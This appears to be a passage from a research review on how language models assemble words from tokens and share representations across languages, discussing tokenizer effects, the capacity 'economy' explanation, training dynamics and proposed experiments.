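A model cannot match a French word with an English one before it has recognised both. When a word is split into several tokens, sharing therefore cannot start until the model has assembled them. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes early evidence that the initial layers assemble words from tokens, including neurons that responded to "Libertarian" when the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the feed-forward steps retrieve a representation of the whole word, which then appears in the state of the word's last token.

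Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of a word. They split English words that the model knows as one token. A split succeeded if the state at its last piece, near the top of the network, resembled the state for the whole word. For example, "po" + "or" worked well but "err" + "or" did not. They then copied the attention output at layer 1, counting from 0, from the run for "poor" into the run for "error". Across thousands of such pairs, this closed 53 per cent of the gap to the state for the word copied from, because attention brings in information about the earlier piece. In pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53 per cent of the gap, so the feed-forward step evidently combines the pieces.

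Most of the assembly was complete by layer 2 for words split into two pieces and by layer 6 for words split into six. Among the 12 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, those with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position needed 5 to 10. The 12-layer models in the transcoder study are of this second type, so features shared across languages may form at a greater relative depth in them than in Llama models.

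Assembly can also fail. The pieces "ad" and "vanced" led to nearly the same predictions as "advanced", but after "advance" and "d" the model predicted endings such as "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word. These experiments tested only English words that also exist as single tokens. Rare words and most long words in poorly covered languages don't exist as single tokens, so they may take longer to assemble.

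In the study by Harrasse and colleagues, an Arabic word took 1.97 tokens on average and an English one 1.53, even though the vocabulary gave each language equal weight. The researchers classed 89 per cent of the Arabic tokens as meaningless fragments, compared with 58 per cent of the English ones. The tokenizer split the Arabic word for "the radar" into "al-r", "ad" and "ar", none of which has an English equivalent. Layers up to 3 reassembled such words. Arabic still reached the common representation at layers 5 and 6, but with weaker activations. When English made up 90 per cent of the training text and Arabic only 2.5 per cent, the Arabic version of "The opposite of 'men' is" did not activate a group of features for men and women that most of the other languages used. Adding that group's features corrected the answer.

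If fragments delay sharing, a better vocabulary should move it to earlier layers. *Alignment without Transfer* tested this by keeping the vocabulary at 64,000 tokens but building it from text in 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. With fewer languages, each gets more whole words, and English and German first became well aligned one layer earlier at each step. Most of the improvement was in layers 0 to 8, because alignment in layers 9 to 15 was already high with any vocabulary. About three quarters of the effect remained after the researchers controlled for overall model quality, which also improved with better vocabularies. Chinese was an exception, as its alignment was slightly lower with the two-language vocabulary than with the five-language one. Relatively few characters cover most written Chinese, so extra vocabulary may add little.

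### Does limited capacity force languages to share?

Dufter and Schütze tested economy by making their small BERT 12 times as wide. Its training text had only 228,000 words in each language, so the larger model had ample room to learn the languages separately. They averaged the four matching scores, for words and sentences at layers 0 and 8:

multilinguality = (words at layer 0 + words at layer 8 + sentences at layer 0 + sentences at layer 8) / 4

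The small model scored 0.70 and the wide one 0.58. The whole drop came from word matching, while sentence matching at layer 8 stayed at 0.97. When each language also had its own position vectors, which removed another link between them, the gap was much larger, with the small model scoring 0.30 and the wide one 0.01. Extra capacity therefore reduced sharing in both cases, but nearly eliminated it only when that link was also missing.

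Evidence from larger models is less favourable to the economy explanation. K and colleagues varied the width of a 12-layer model. The gap between Fake-English and Russian shrank from 18.9 to 13.3 points as the model grew from 4 to 133 million parameters, then rose slightly to 14.2 at 283 million. Economy predicts that the gap should widen as small models grow, although very small models may have been too weak to learn either language well. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of capacity from that of the amount there is to learn.

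If models share features across languages to save capacity, sharing should appear once capacity becomes scarce. In Dufter and Schütze's models, sharing did rise late, when predictions had almost stopped improving. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found a similar pattern in a small version of BLOOM. After 1,000 training steps, a simple classifier could identify a token's language well at every layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy at the first layer had fallen to 57 per cent. Across the later layers, accuracy rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then rose again towards the output. The vocabulary had not changed, so shared tokens alone cannot explain the drop at the first layer. Over the same period, the neurons that responded to particular concepts, such as a house, became more alike across languages, especially in the middle layers.

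Riemenschneider and Frank argue that the model first learns each language separately and then compresses them. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) fits this account, since the parts of BLOOM that make verbs agree with their subjects also became more similar between languages during training. But this gradual increase does not show that limited capacity caused the similarity. It could also be gradual because a model has to learn what "house" and "casa" mean before it can represent them alike.

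Other studies found sharing much earlier in training. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports that similarity in the middle layers rose after as few as 5,000 training steps. Adding translated texts to the training data helped mainly in the early phases. In *Alignment without Transfer*, the benefit of a better vocabulary appeared in the lower layers after 2 to 5 billion of a planned 30 billion tokens. A model with a billion parameters has probably not run out of capacity by then, so the need to save capacity is a less convincing explanation for why sharing begins.

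In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used interventions instead of similarity measures. They repeated Dumas and colleagues' experiment with averaged concepts at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. From early in training, a concept averaged over other languages led to the correct translation about as often as ordinary translation did, or more often, for most language pairs. Languages with more training text fitted the common representation better. However, EuroLLM's training text included translations. The text also totalled 4 trillion tokens, so if the 26 points were evenly spaced, they would be about 150 billion tokens apart, and "early" here could still be later than the end of a smaller model's training.

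Economy also suggests that sharing should make a second language cheap to learn. *Alignment without Transfer* compared models trained on one language with models trained on that language and English, after the same amount of text in the language itself:

transfer = (loss of the one-language model − loss of the two-language model) / loss of the one-language model

The average was −0.55 per cent, so adding English made predictions in the other language slightly worse. Predictions improved most for French, barely changed for German, and got worse for Arabic and Chinese. Learning a second language in the same number of parameters therefore did little harm, which is consistent with the economy explanation, but better alignment in the lower layers did not reduce that harm. Better alignment did accompany more sharing of facts. The researchers switched off the 100 neurons most important for a fact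 in one language, then divided the damage in the other language by the damage from switching off that language's own neurons. For English and Arabic, this ratio rose from 0.10 with the 419-language vocabulary to 0.33 with the two-language one.

### From the explanations to a layer

Only shared tokens would make shared features peak at the bottom of the network, and experiments that removed them showed that they contribute little to transfer between languages. Words can still correspond at the first layer because languages use them in similar ways. But neither shared tokens nor similar usage would let the first layer represent a word problem, because its meaning depends on how its words combine.

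Reuse explains why sharing rises and output pressure explains why it ends, so together they imply a peak in the middle of the network, though not necessarily at exactly half depth. Llama 2 7B assembles most split English words within its first seven layers, so representations of the languages it handles well could converge in the first third of the network. For languages whose words are split into many pieces, this should happen in later layers. Reuse therefore gives a reason to expect sharing to begin in the first half of a network, but it also implies at least as much sharing in the layers that do the common work.

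Economy remains largely untested in current models. To test it properly, researchers would need to train decoder-only models of several widths on the same text, with the same number of layers, and measure sharing at each layer. Output pressure hasn't been tested directly either. Researchers could train one model to answer questions in the language they were asked in and another to answer the same questions always in English. If output pressure causes the fall in sharing at the top layers, that fall should nearly disappear in the second model. To see whether the meeting point moves down during training, as reuse predicts, they would need many snapshots from one training run. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) saved 200 snapshots of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned nine languages without deliberately added translations.
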